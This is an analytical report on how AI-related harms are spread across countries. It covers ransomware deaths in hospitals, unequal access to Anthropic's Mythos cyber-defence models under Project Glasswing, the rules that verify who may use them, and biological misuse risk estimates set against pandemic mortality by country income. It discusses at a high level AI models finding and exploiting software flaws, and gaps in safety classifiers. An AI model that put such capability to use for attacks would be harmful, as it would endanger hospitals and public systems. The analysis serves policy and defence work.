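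By late September the two trusts had postponed 1,710 procedures and 10,152 outpatient appointments, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Two-thirds of the postponed procedures fell in the first two weeks, but only about a fifth of the appointments did. The hospitals seem to have restored surgery first, while people with less urgent problems kept having appointments postponed for much of the summer. Family doctors in three boroughs waited more than ten weeks for Synnovis to resume their testing on 15 August, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack*.

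Synnovis put its own costs at about £33 million. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of harm to patients and one confirmed death. NHS England's updates give totals for each trust but not the patients' income or ethnicity. Those details could matter in this part of London, where many people have sickle cell disease. The disease mainly affects people of African and Caribbean descent and can require regular transfusions, so a shortage of matched blood would be especially dangerous for these patients. The published totals don't show whether they waited longer than others.

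### Deaths among American hospital patients

The strongest evidence that ransomware kills comes from Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), a study of US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They matched a database of ransomware attacks, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals, to the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer Medicare patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks.

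Measuring deaths was harder. Patients who happen to be in hospital on a given day are sicker on average than those who went home in the weeks before, because sick people stay longer. The researchers therefore compared this difference in attacked hospitals with the same difference in similar hospitals elsewhere in the state:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A₁ is the death rate among patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began, and A₀ is the rate among patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had already left. C₁ and C₀ are the same rates at the comparison hospitals. The researchers left out nearby hospitals because diverted patients might have crowded them. As a check, they repeated the comparison with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

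The study found 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, on top of a normal rate of about 37. With the first comparison group, the margin of error runs from roughly 4 to 21 extra deaths. Straw and colleagues report that the study estimated a total of 69 to 76 extra deaths, or about one a month. That estimate covers only Medicare patients, so the total for all patients was probably higher.

An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, also called *Hacked to Pieces?*, breaks the deaths down further.

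| Estimate | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, published version | 13–14 | 34–38% |
| All patients, draft | 8–12 | 21–36% |
| Attacks that visibly disrupted care, draft | 13–19 | 36–55% |
| Black patients, draft | 22–23 | 62–73% |

In the draft, the increase for Black patients was roughly two to three times the average. McGlave and colleagues link this to research showing that Black patients' care suffers more when hospitals are overstretched. The size of the racial gap is less certain than its direction, because the supplement to the published version has no table by race and the overall estimate changed noticeably between versions. According to Straw and colleagues, the published analysis found larger effects among intensive care patients and people with several illnesses. The data would also allow a separate estimate for patients who qualified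 for Medicaid, the insurance scheme for people on low incomes. These patients made up about a third of admissions.

Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths there. Straw and colleagues, however, report that during a single attack the share of cardiac arrest patients at neighbouring hospitals who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. The number of such patients was small, but crowded wards and longer ambulance rides would do the most damage in emergencies like cardiac arrest.

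### Who gets attacked and who can cope

Criminals prefer victims who can pay, and a highly digital economy gives them more systems to lock, so cyber harm shifts toward the rich. But old software, scarce technicians and a lack of alternative services make each successful attack worse for the poor.

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) found that attacked American hospitals had average revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for the others. They were also more likely to be profitable and to run a trauma centre. Both groups had similarly advanced IT, which gives little support to the common belief that criminals target the hospitals with the most outdated systems. However, the study had no data on failed attacks, and large hospitals may be breached more often simply because they have more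 employees who might open a malicious email.

*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) supports the second mechanism. Rural and urban hospitals lost similar shares of their inpatients, but rural patients had much farther to go to reach another hospital. The first row below follows from hospital counts in McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, and the other rows come from the rural study.

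| | Urban hospitals | Rural hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Share attacked, 2016–2021 | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Fall in inpatient admissions, first week | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| Fall in outpatient visits, first week | 22.0% | 35.3% |
| Fall in emergency visits, first week | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Distance and travel time to nearest unattacked hospital | Baseline | 4–7 times greater |

Emergency visits may have fallen less at rural hospitals because patients had nowhere else to go, in which case the smaller drop is bad news.

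Urban hospitals were about 2.6 times as likely as rural hospitals to suffer an attack, so expected harm is higher for a rural hospital only if an attack there does more than 2.6 times as much damage. A journey four times as long might increase the harm to a stroke patient by that much, but probably not the harm to someone who needs a routine scan. Nobody has measured how the damage compares. In July 2026 the US National Institutes of Health funded a study that McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, describes as the first of long-term effects on rural and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

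The first mechanism also depends on how attackers work. A gang that breaks in by hand has to choose its victims, whereas WannaCry spread to any vulnerable computer it could reach, whether or not the owner could pay. Being poor gives a target some protection from gangs that choose, but AI could weaken it. Suppose a break-in takes $20,000 of skilled labour and a small clinic has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is $5,000, so the gang leaves the clinic alone. If an AI model cuts the labour cost to $1,000, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its finances and defences haven't changed.

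### The gap in defences

Small organisations and poorer regions would have weaker defences in that situation. In the World Economic Forum's survey of executives and security specialists for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to call their cyber resilience insufficient. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84% of respondents were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Worldwide, 31% of respondents had little confidence in their country's response to a major attack, up from 26% a year earlier.

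These are opinions, and people in a country that has been through an attack like Costa Rica's may be less confident partly because they are better informed. A survey of this kind also tends to miss the worst-defended places, since a clinic with no security specialist has nobody to answer it. The regional figures are therefore poor measures of actual security, though the difference between large and small organisations fits what is known about their budgets and staff.

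The same survey found that 87% of respondents regard AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Akshay Joshi, who heads the Forum's cybersecurity centre, said in *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026) that AI is moving both attack and defence from human pace to machine speed. Faster attacks leave less time to install updates, which matters most to organisations that already take months to install them.

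### Attacks on many places at once

In all of these cases, most of the surrounding system kept working. London ambulances could drive to another hospital, and surgeons elsewhere could use the diverted organs. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that WannaCry would have cost £35 million in lost hospital activity if it had infected every trust, assuming each trust lost only as much as the infected ones did. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would happen if too few working hospitals were left to take the extra patients. In that case, the harm could grow much faster than the number of hospitals attacked.

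Who is harmed most could also change. A city normally copes better than a village because it has several hospitals, but it would lose much of that advantage if an attack disabled all of them. A clinic in Liberia that keeps its records on paper might carry on almost as usual, at least until it ran out of medicines that arrive through a computerised port. Ransomware records can't show which effect would be larger, because they cover attacks by people who wanted money and usually had a reason to let the victim recover. Someone intent on mass harm would destroy the data, or cut the power and water that even a hospital working on paper needs.

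Outside help with recovery would also be harder to get. Costa Rica had help from the United States, Spain and Microsoft in 2022, and the US government later gave it $25 million to strengthen its defences. If an attack hit all three countries at the same time, American and Spanish engineers would be busy with their own countries' systems.

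## Project Glasswing and unequal access to AI cyber defence

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has let selected organisations use its strongest models to look for flaws in their own software, so they can repair them before a criminal finds them. Costa Rica, by contrast, received foreign help after a gang had already shut down its finance ministry. Keeping the models from the public is an upstream measure that restrains attackers everywhere at once. The repairs are a downstream measure, and they first benefit the organisations Anthropic picks and the people who use their software.

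### From April to December 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also found ways to exploit many of them without human guidance. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, and that defenders had to act first. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic feared large AI-driven attacks within the year.

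The first group had about 50 members. Besides itself, Anthropic named eleven, all American: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the nonprofit Linux Foundation; and one bank, JPMorganChase. It did not name the other 40 or so. British banks that compete with JPMorganChase could reasonably object to its head start. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, much of it to companies that could easily have paid, and gave $4 million in cash to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

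Organisations outside the group spent the next two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, health care and communications sectors. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, roughly 200 each.

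Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two newer models: Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public version with filters against dangerous requests. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's evidence consisted of one narrow way around the filters, which had turned up minor flaws that rival public models could also find. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

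Access has widened since then. In August Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. In October it opened a programme that any security team or individual researcher can apply to. The newest model, Mythos 5.2, costs less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost after the free credits ran out, based on the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

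### The countries on the June list

Anthropic did not publish the names of the countries it added in June. The *Financial Times* obtained them from a source, and Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list:

- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
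- India, Japan and South Korea

Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names some of the organisations: Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, the American software company Okta, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Fourteen of the fifteen countries are high-income by the World Bank's classification, and India is lower-middle-income. None is low-income, and none is upper-middle-income, as Brazil and South Africa are. None is in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, Central Asia, South-East Asia or the eastern half of Europe. Among the World Economic Forum's respondents, those in Latin America had the least confidence in their countries' defences.

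About 2.4 billion people, or 30% of humanity, live in the sixteen countries on the list, including the United States, but that figure overstates how widely access is shared. About 1.45 billion of them live in India, where, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, only a small number of unnamed organisations got access. The other fifteen countries are home to about 12% of humanity.

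The list records where partners have their offices, though, and their customers may live anywhere. Anthropic says that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many more countries than the ones they work in. A flaw that Samsung fixes in Seoul is also fixed on phones in Lagos, provided those phones still get updates. So the list is good evidence of who can scan their own systems, but much weaker evidence of who benefits.

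### Choosing by total reach

Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts the model for some partners. It described the April selection in similar terms in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), with priority for companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects "hundreds of millions of users".

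With only 50 or 200 places available, it is sensible to start with the most widely used software. A repair to Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, protects more people than a repair to any one country's tax software. It also helps small countries, because a ministry in Monrovia runs mostly on the same operating systems, browsers and databases as one in Berlin.

Software that serves only one country usually can't meet the figure of 100 million people, however completely that country depends on it, because only about sixteen countries have populations that large. The digital health record that Costa Rica had to switch off in 2022 serves a nation of about five million. If a planner multiplies the number of people affected by the average harm to each, an attack on that record would have to do more than 20 times as much harm per person to rank above an attack that affects 100 million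 people. It could do that much harm, since a patient whose record disappears might miss months of treatment, while a flaw in a video player might delay most of its users by only a few minutes. A planner who ranks by reach alone would not account for this difference.

Anthropic says only that "most" of the new partners reach 100 million, so the figure is a guide that allows exceptions. Anthropic could reserve a few places for software on which most of a single country's public services depend. Twenty such places would be a tenth of the programme as it stood in June. Twenty large vendors would then have to wait, and some of them might have fixed flaws that affect those same countries.

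### How a repair reaches a computer

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, someone confirms it is real and reports it to the maker, the maker writes and publishes a fix, and each user installs it. Mythos-class models have made finding flaws fast. Anthropic now regards checking, reporting and fixing them as the bottleneck, and some partners also use the model to write fixes. Anthropic can't control whether users install the fixes, and the makers mostly can't either.

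Three of Anthropic's examples from April show that fixes reach some users more easily than others. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a component that handles video inside many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, it combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. The maintainers have fixed all three, but firewall owners still have to install the OpenBSD update. The FFmpeg fix is harder to distribute because every company that built a copy into its product has to issue its own update, and the owner of a cheap television box whose manufacturer has closed down will never receive one.

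| Kind of system | Who has to act after the fix exists | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Online service, or a browser that updates itself | The provider | Almost nobody |
| Supported operating system on an office computer | Each organisation | Offices without a technician |
| Component inside another product | The product's maker, then each owner | Owners of abandoned products |
| Obsolete system that its maker no longer supports | Nobody can; the owner has to replace it | Everyone who still runs it |
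| Software written for one ministry or utility | Its own programmers, if anyone has scanned it | Everyone who depends on it |

A user in Liberia gets the fix for the first kind of system on the same day as a user in California. For systems further down the table, protection depends increasingly on local money and staff. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and the English hospitals whose computers it locked had not installed the update on them.

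Suppose three shares decide how much of the danger from serious flaws a country gets rid of: the share of flaws that sit in software somebody scans (*s*), the share of those that the makers fix (*f*), and the share of machines that receive the fix in time (*i*). If the three are independent, the country closes off *s* × *f* × *i* of the danger. With invented but plausible numbers:

| | Well-staffed country | Poorly staffed country |
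|---|---|---|
| Flaws in scanned software (*s*) | 80% | 50% |
| Fixed by the maker (*f*) | 90% | 90% |
| Installed in time (*i*) | 95% | 30% |
| Danger closed off | 68% | 13.5% |

If Anthropic gave the poorly staffed country enough access to raise its scanned share to 80%, the result would rise from 13.5% to about 22%. Hiring technicians to double the installed share to 60% would raise it to 27% instead, and doing both would raise it to 43%. On these numbers, a place in Glasswing would help the country, but people to install updates would help it more. Anthropic's policy proposals ask the US government to pay for this sort of help at American utilities.

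Publishing a fix can even make slow countries worse off. Attackers compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what changed, and learn where the flaw was. Let *u* be the chance that criminals exploit a flaw within a year if nobody publishes a fix, and *v* the higher chance once a fix is public and a machine hasn't installed it. The average machine is safer after publication only if

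(1 − *i*) × *v* < *u*

With *u* at 40% and *v* at 90%, the country benefits only if at least 56% of its machines have the update. The risk to the average machine would rise from 40% to 63% in the poorly staffed country, where 30% have the update, and fall to under 5% in the well-staffed one.

That calculation depends on how likely criminals are to find the flaw by themselves, and Anthropic expects this to change. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. If *u* rises to 80%, the poorly staffed country is better off with publication too, since 63% is less than 80%. Leaving flaws alone because some users can't keep up would therefore not be a good policy for long. But the faster partners find flaws, the more updates an understaffed office has to install, and 10,000 findings in two months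 means many updates. Anthropic already keeps the details of a flaw secret until a fix is in place. For systems that poor countries use heavily, makers could also warn national response teams a week or two before they publish.

### The International Monetary Fund's warning

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world's financial system, addressed the subject in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), a month after Anthropic's announcement. The IMF argues that one flaw can expose many banks at once because banks in different countries use the same software, cloud services and payment networks. Attackers with a capable model can find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can install the fix. A serious attack could leave several institutions short of cash at the same time, and withdrawals by frightened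 depositors or forced asset sales could spread the losses to banks that were not attacked. In a longer IMF note from June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) likewise worry more about speed and shared systems than about new kinds of attack.

Near the end of its May warning, the IMF says that emerging and developing economies, which often have fewer resources, "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weak defences. It recommends more information sharing, international coordination and help with building skills.

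The IMF says only that attacks may shift to countries with weaker defences, and it doesn't estimate how many. But the shift is plausible, and it would make unequal access worse than a delay in getting protection. Suppose a gang can mount ten attacks a year and picks the targets with the best expected return. If banks in rich countries repair their systems and banks in poor countries don't, some of the ten attacks will move to the poor countries, which will then suffer more attacks even though their defences are no weaker than before. How many move depends on how much money there is to steal, and criminals who want large ransoms will keep trying rich targets for a while.

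The IMF says that closed, specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, because an attacker cannot simply read it. This gives some protection to a small country's central bank with an old, locally written payment system, but it may leave the bank more exposed later. Outside researchers can't read the code either, so nobody will have repaired the system by the time models get better at testing programs without seeing their code, which some Glasswing partners already use Mythos to do. The IMF expects this kind of protection to erode quickly.

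### Why Anthropic restricts access

A model that can find software flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal gang, and equally well. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Filters that stop attackers without stopping defenders are hard to build because the two often make the same requests. People in places where software updates take longest have the most to lose from a premature release. The restriction therefore protects many people who have no access to the model, and a Liberian official who cared only about Liberia could reasonably have supported it in April.

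Each new partner also gives intruders another way to gain access to the model. If every partner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an intruder use its access, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for *n* partners. That is about 5% for 50 partners and 18% for 200. Anthropic thinks that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools, and with that many partners a breach would be practically certain. The damage from each breach would be limited because partners use the model over the internet and never hold its files. An intruder could use a stolen login until somebody noticed, but couldn't copy the model. Anthropic keeps records of use for 30 days by default, partly to detect such intrusions.

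The company therefore demands more security for more dangerous uses. The present rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and checking whether a flaw is real. An organisation needs a paid plan, proof of identity and business registration, and secure logins. From 15 December the logins must resist fake sign-in pages. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
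- Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and writing attack code. It requires background checks and company-controlled devices, and most in-house teams must show something like a recognised security certificate, professional qualifications or published research.
- Specialized Access covers attacks on test targets such as power grids and systems for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and allows at most 25 users.

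A small utility would struggle to meet the second list of requirements, but it probably doesn't need to, because Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. A competent office could arrange nearly everything Defense Access requires within a month. Applicants that lack even those basics are the hardest to help, and their logins are also the easiest to steal.

Nationality can still matter. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that include an applicant's legal environment and the risks that somebody will divert the model to other uses or compel the applicant to hand over access. A bank in a country where the security police can demand any company's passwords might be refused for the last reason, however good its engineers are. Anthropic has reason to refuse, since the police might use the model against dissidents or neighbouring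 states. But the refusal would leave the bank's customers, who didn't choose the police, less protected from cyberattacks.

Some of this conflict goes away if defenders receive the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of suggested repairs can do much less harm. Claude Security works this way, and Anthropic is helping security companies build similar products. The same announcement offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. That is almost nine times the cash donations made in April, though credits are worth less to a volunteer than cash.

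Claude Security, however, scans code that the customer owns, so a clinic that bought its records system from a vendor has nothing to scan. Most small organisations are in that position. They need their vendor to have access to such tools, and they need someone to install the fixes the vendor sends.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI released a restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, soon after Mythos Preview. In June, Axios said OpenAI was already running a two-tier system in which it vets researchers and organisations before giving them models that speed up defence. According to the IMF, Anthropic's controlled release showed how quickly the danger was growing, while OpenAI assumed that attacks would grow anyway and focused on equipping many defenders quickly.

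In April, Anthropic chose partners by the importance of their code, so a small organisation in a small country had no obvious way to qualify. OpenAI checked whether applicants were genuine defenders, a test such an organisation can pass if it has heard of the programme and has documents that an American company will recognise. Anthropic adopted much the same approach in October. By then both companies had dealt with the US government's interest in who got access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

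### Dependence on American companies

Complaints about unequal access between countries concern both safety and power. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute, deals mainly with power. By early June, the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, OpenAI had given the European Commission access to its own model, and Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU. Most other governments and central banks had no access. Chatham House warns that they could come to depend on American firms for their security, and that governments without access lack the information to prepare for a crisis.

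Chatham House sees two options for "middle powers", countries with some influence but no leading AI companies. One is alignment, in which a country offers data, energy or favourable treatment to an American or Chinese company and hopes for access in return. The other is coordination, in which countries share warnings, send emergency teams across borders, bargain with the companies as a bloc and keep private channels open for a crisis. The institute prefers coordination, partly because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

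The US order came nine days after the commentary appeared, and it made no exception for citizens of Britain, Canada or Australia. American organisations also lost the models, but they were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has linked an attack to it. Still, an ally that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have lost it overnight for reasons it could not have influenced.

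Coordination could still leave out countries with little bargaining power. The network that Chatham House wants to strengthen includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and companies want their business and goodwill. Liberia has little to offer those companies. It would gain if the network negotiated for everyone, but could lose if the members took all the available places.

Access also helps poorer countries only if their institutions can use it. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an essay in *Just Security*, Bulelani Jili, a scholar of technology in Africa, discusses what models like Mythos mean for both access and institutional capacity. Digital sovereignty is a state's control over its own networks, data and technology. In an earlier essay that draws on research in Kenya, *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Jili argues that pursuing it does not always make a country more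 autonomous and can deepen its dependence. A ministry that gains the right to run Mythos but has no one who can assess 300 reported flaws will probably hire a foreign contractor, and will then depend on both the contractor and Anthropic.

Managed services, for which Anthropic accepts applications under the current rules, might suit countries in that position. An approved organisation's staff run the model on a customer's systems and hand over only finished work, such as repaired code. A regional response team could apply once and then scan the tax, payroll and health systems of a dozen small states. Only one set of secure logins would need guarding, and only one group of engineers would need training. The states would still have to pay programmers to maintain the code afterwards, and Anthropic or the US government could switch the service off.

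## Pandemic deaths by country and biological misuse assessments

Anthropic examines biological attackers and safeguards at length in its risk reports but gives deaths only as totals. Past pandemics offer some evidence of how deaths might be distributed across countries. Researchers have estimated deaths by country for the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, and the split between rich and poor countries was quite different in the two.

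### Uplift and safeguards

Anthropic assesses two biological threats separately. The first is a novice making a known weapon, and Anthropic has applied stronger protections against this since Opus 4. The second is a well-funded team making a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Under its policy, Anthropic considers a model to reach the higher threshold for this second threat if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

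In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but placed it below the higher threshold. It admitted that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover any model that could "significantly help" such attackers, and now covers only one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the older wording.

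For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate the result. The uplift scale runs from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, indicating that the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so the result depends heavily on who does the rating. MCNAIR, in its independent review of Anthropic's judgement, also points out that the judgement relies heavily on tests run by people.

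In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through a set of laboratory tasks. Half had the internet, and the other half also had AI models with the biological filters switched off. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The pooled results suggest that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The models were from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. The trial tested only what novices can do, so it doesn't show which people a successful novice would harm.

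Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Because some users attempt such misuse, safeguards matter as much as uplift. In February, Anthropic knew of no public method for getting past its classifiers on biological questions in general. But for eleven months, until April, those classifiers weren't running on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, The Next Web reports, and many of the firms that vetted them couldn't have screened out a would-be attacker. A model searched the conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that weren't explained by the work of Anthropic's own teams or by deliberate testing. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, and it now also applies the August rating of "low" to February.

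### From a probability to a number of deaths

Anthropic's August report contains rough probabilities for new weapons, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one:

- Each group with the resources has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- Each success has a 5–20% chance per decade of ending in a release, whether deliberate or accidental.

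Multiplying these inputs gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one group. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is the combined chance for ten such groups. He thinks several inputs are too low, partly because Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist.

Anthropic expects that a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. It also says that a 1% yearly chance of another event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. This is consistent with an IMF forecast, quoted in the February report, that put the lost output at $28 trillion by 2025, since 1% of that is $280 billion. In the same passage, the IMF mentions a setback to living standards "across all country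 groups", but Anthropic doesn't compare the groups.

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which he worked on at the research institute GovAI, converts uplift into expected deaths. It considers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could succeed in the laboratory, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the disease spreads widely, and the number of deaths if it does.

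Righetti estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates. Their median for expected deaths with AI was 8,000 and their upper bound was 250,000, so the estimates are too uncertain to rely heavily on any one figure.

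Righetti equates the 12,000 additional deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. American regulators use similar values for American lives. If an assessor instead valued each life in proportion to national income per person, a Liberian death would count for about a hundredth of an American one, and an epidemic with the same death toll would look far less serious in dollars if most of its victims lived in poor countries.

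Righetti's last term, the number of deaths if the disease spreads widely, is a single worldwide figure of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Anthropic's February report also uses a worldwide average, quoting an estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population. Few countries had death rates close to that average.

### The influenza of 1918–1920

In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) estimated how many people a pandemic like that of 1918–1920 would kill in a modern population. They used death registrations from the 27 countries whose records they considered good enough to calculate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period. This method doesn't depend on the recorded cause of death, which could be pneumonia or heart failure for a patient who had influenza. They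 then used regression to relate each country's excess mortality to its income per head, and applied that relationship to the incomes and populations of 2004.

Death rates varied more than 30-fold between countries, according to HealthDay, and income explained much of the difference. The projection for 2004 was 62 million deaths, with a likely range of 51 to 81 million. Medical Xpress (2006), citing Harvard's announcement of the study, reported that about 96% of these deaths would occur in developing countries.

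That 96% partly reflects where people live. Developing countries had about 5.2 billion of the world's 6.4 billion people in 2004, so 81% of deaths would have occurred there even if the pandemic were equally deadly everywhere. The projection implies that about 1.1% of people in developing countries would die, compared with about 0.2% in developed ones. A person in a developing country would therefore be roughly five times as likely to die, a much smaller gap than the 24 to 1 ratio of total deaths.

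The historical records are uneven too. In Japan, registered deaths put the toll of the pandemic between 257,000 and 481,000. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts for each prefecture instead and found a loss of about 2 million people. Population counts can also fall because fewer babies are born, so not all of the difference need be missing deaths. If registration was generally worse in poorer places, though, the true gap between rich and poor would be wider than the registers show. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* collects some of the estimates for other places:

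| Place | Share of the population lost |
|---|---|
| Denmark | about 0.2% |
| Montevideo, respiratory deaths, 1918 and 1919 together | 0.27% |
| Japan, from death registers | 0.47–0.88% |
| Japan, from population counts | 3.6–3.7% |
| Kenya | 4.0–5.8% |
| Worst-hit Indian province | up to 8% |

These figures come from different methods, so small differences between rows mean little, but method alone is unlikely to explain a 40-fold gap between Denmark and central India. The cause of that gap is uncertain. History News Network's *World Death Toll Of a Flu Pandemic Would Be 62 Million* mentions nutrition and crowding as possible reasons. Access to modern medicine can't explain it, because no country in 1918 had antibiotics, influenza vaccines or intensive care. Rich countries now have all three, which could widen the gap in a future pandemic, but better nutrition in much of Asia could narrow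 it.

The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson questioned the projection for rich countries. CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* reports that Murray and colleagues assumed higher incomes would cut mortality in the developed world to a third of its 1918 level, which Ferguson called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". Without that reduction, deaths in rich countries would triple from about 2.5 million to 7.5 million, and the developing world's share of all deaths would fall from 96% to 89%. Ferguson's objection matters a good deal to planners in rich countries, but most deaths would still occur in the developing world. Ferguson also pointed out that nobody knew how a pandemic would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV, most of whom were in poorer countries.

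### COVID-19 by country income

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people had died in 2020 and 2021 than would normally have been expected. Governments had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. The WHO divided its total by country income, and dividing again by population, in round figures, gives a rate for each group:

| Country income | Share of excess deaths | Population | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
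|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 1.2 billion | about 190 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 2.5 billion | about 170 |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 3.4 billion | about 230 |
| Low | 4% | 0.7 billion | about 85 |

Countries outside the high-income group had 85% of the deaths and about 85% of the world's population, so the average risk was nearly the same inside and outside the rich world. Low-income countries even appear to have had the lowest risk. The influenza projection, by contrast, had a fivefold gap.

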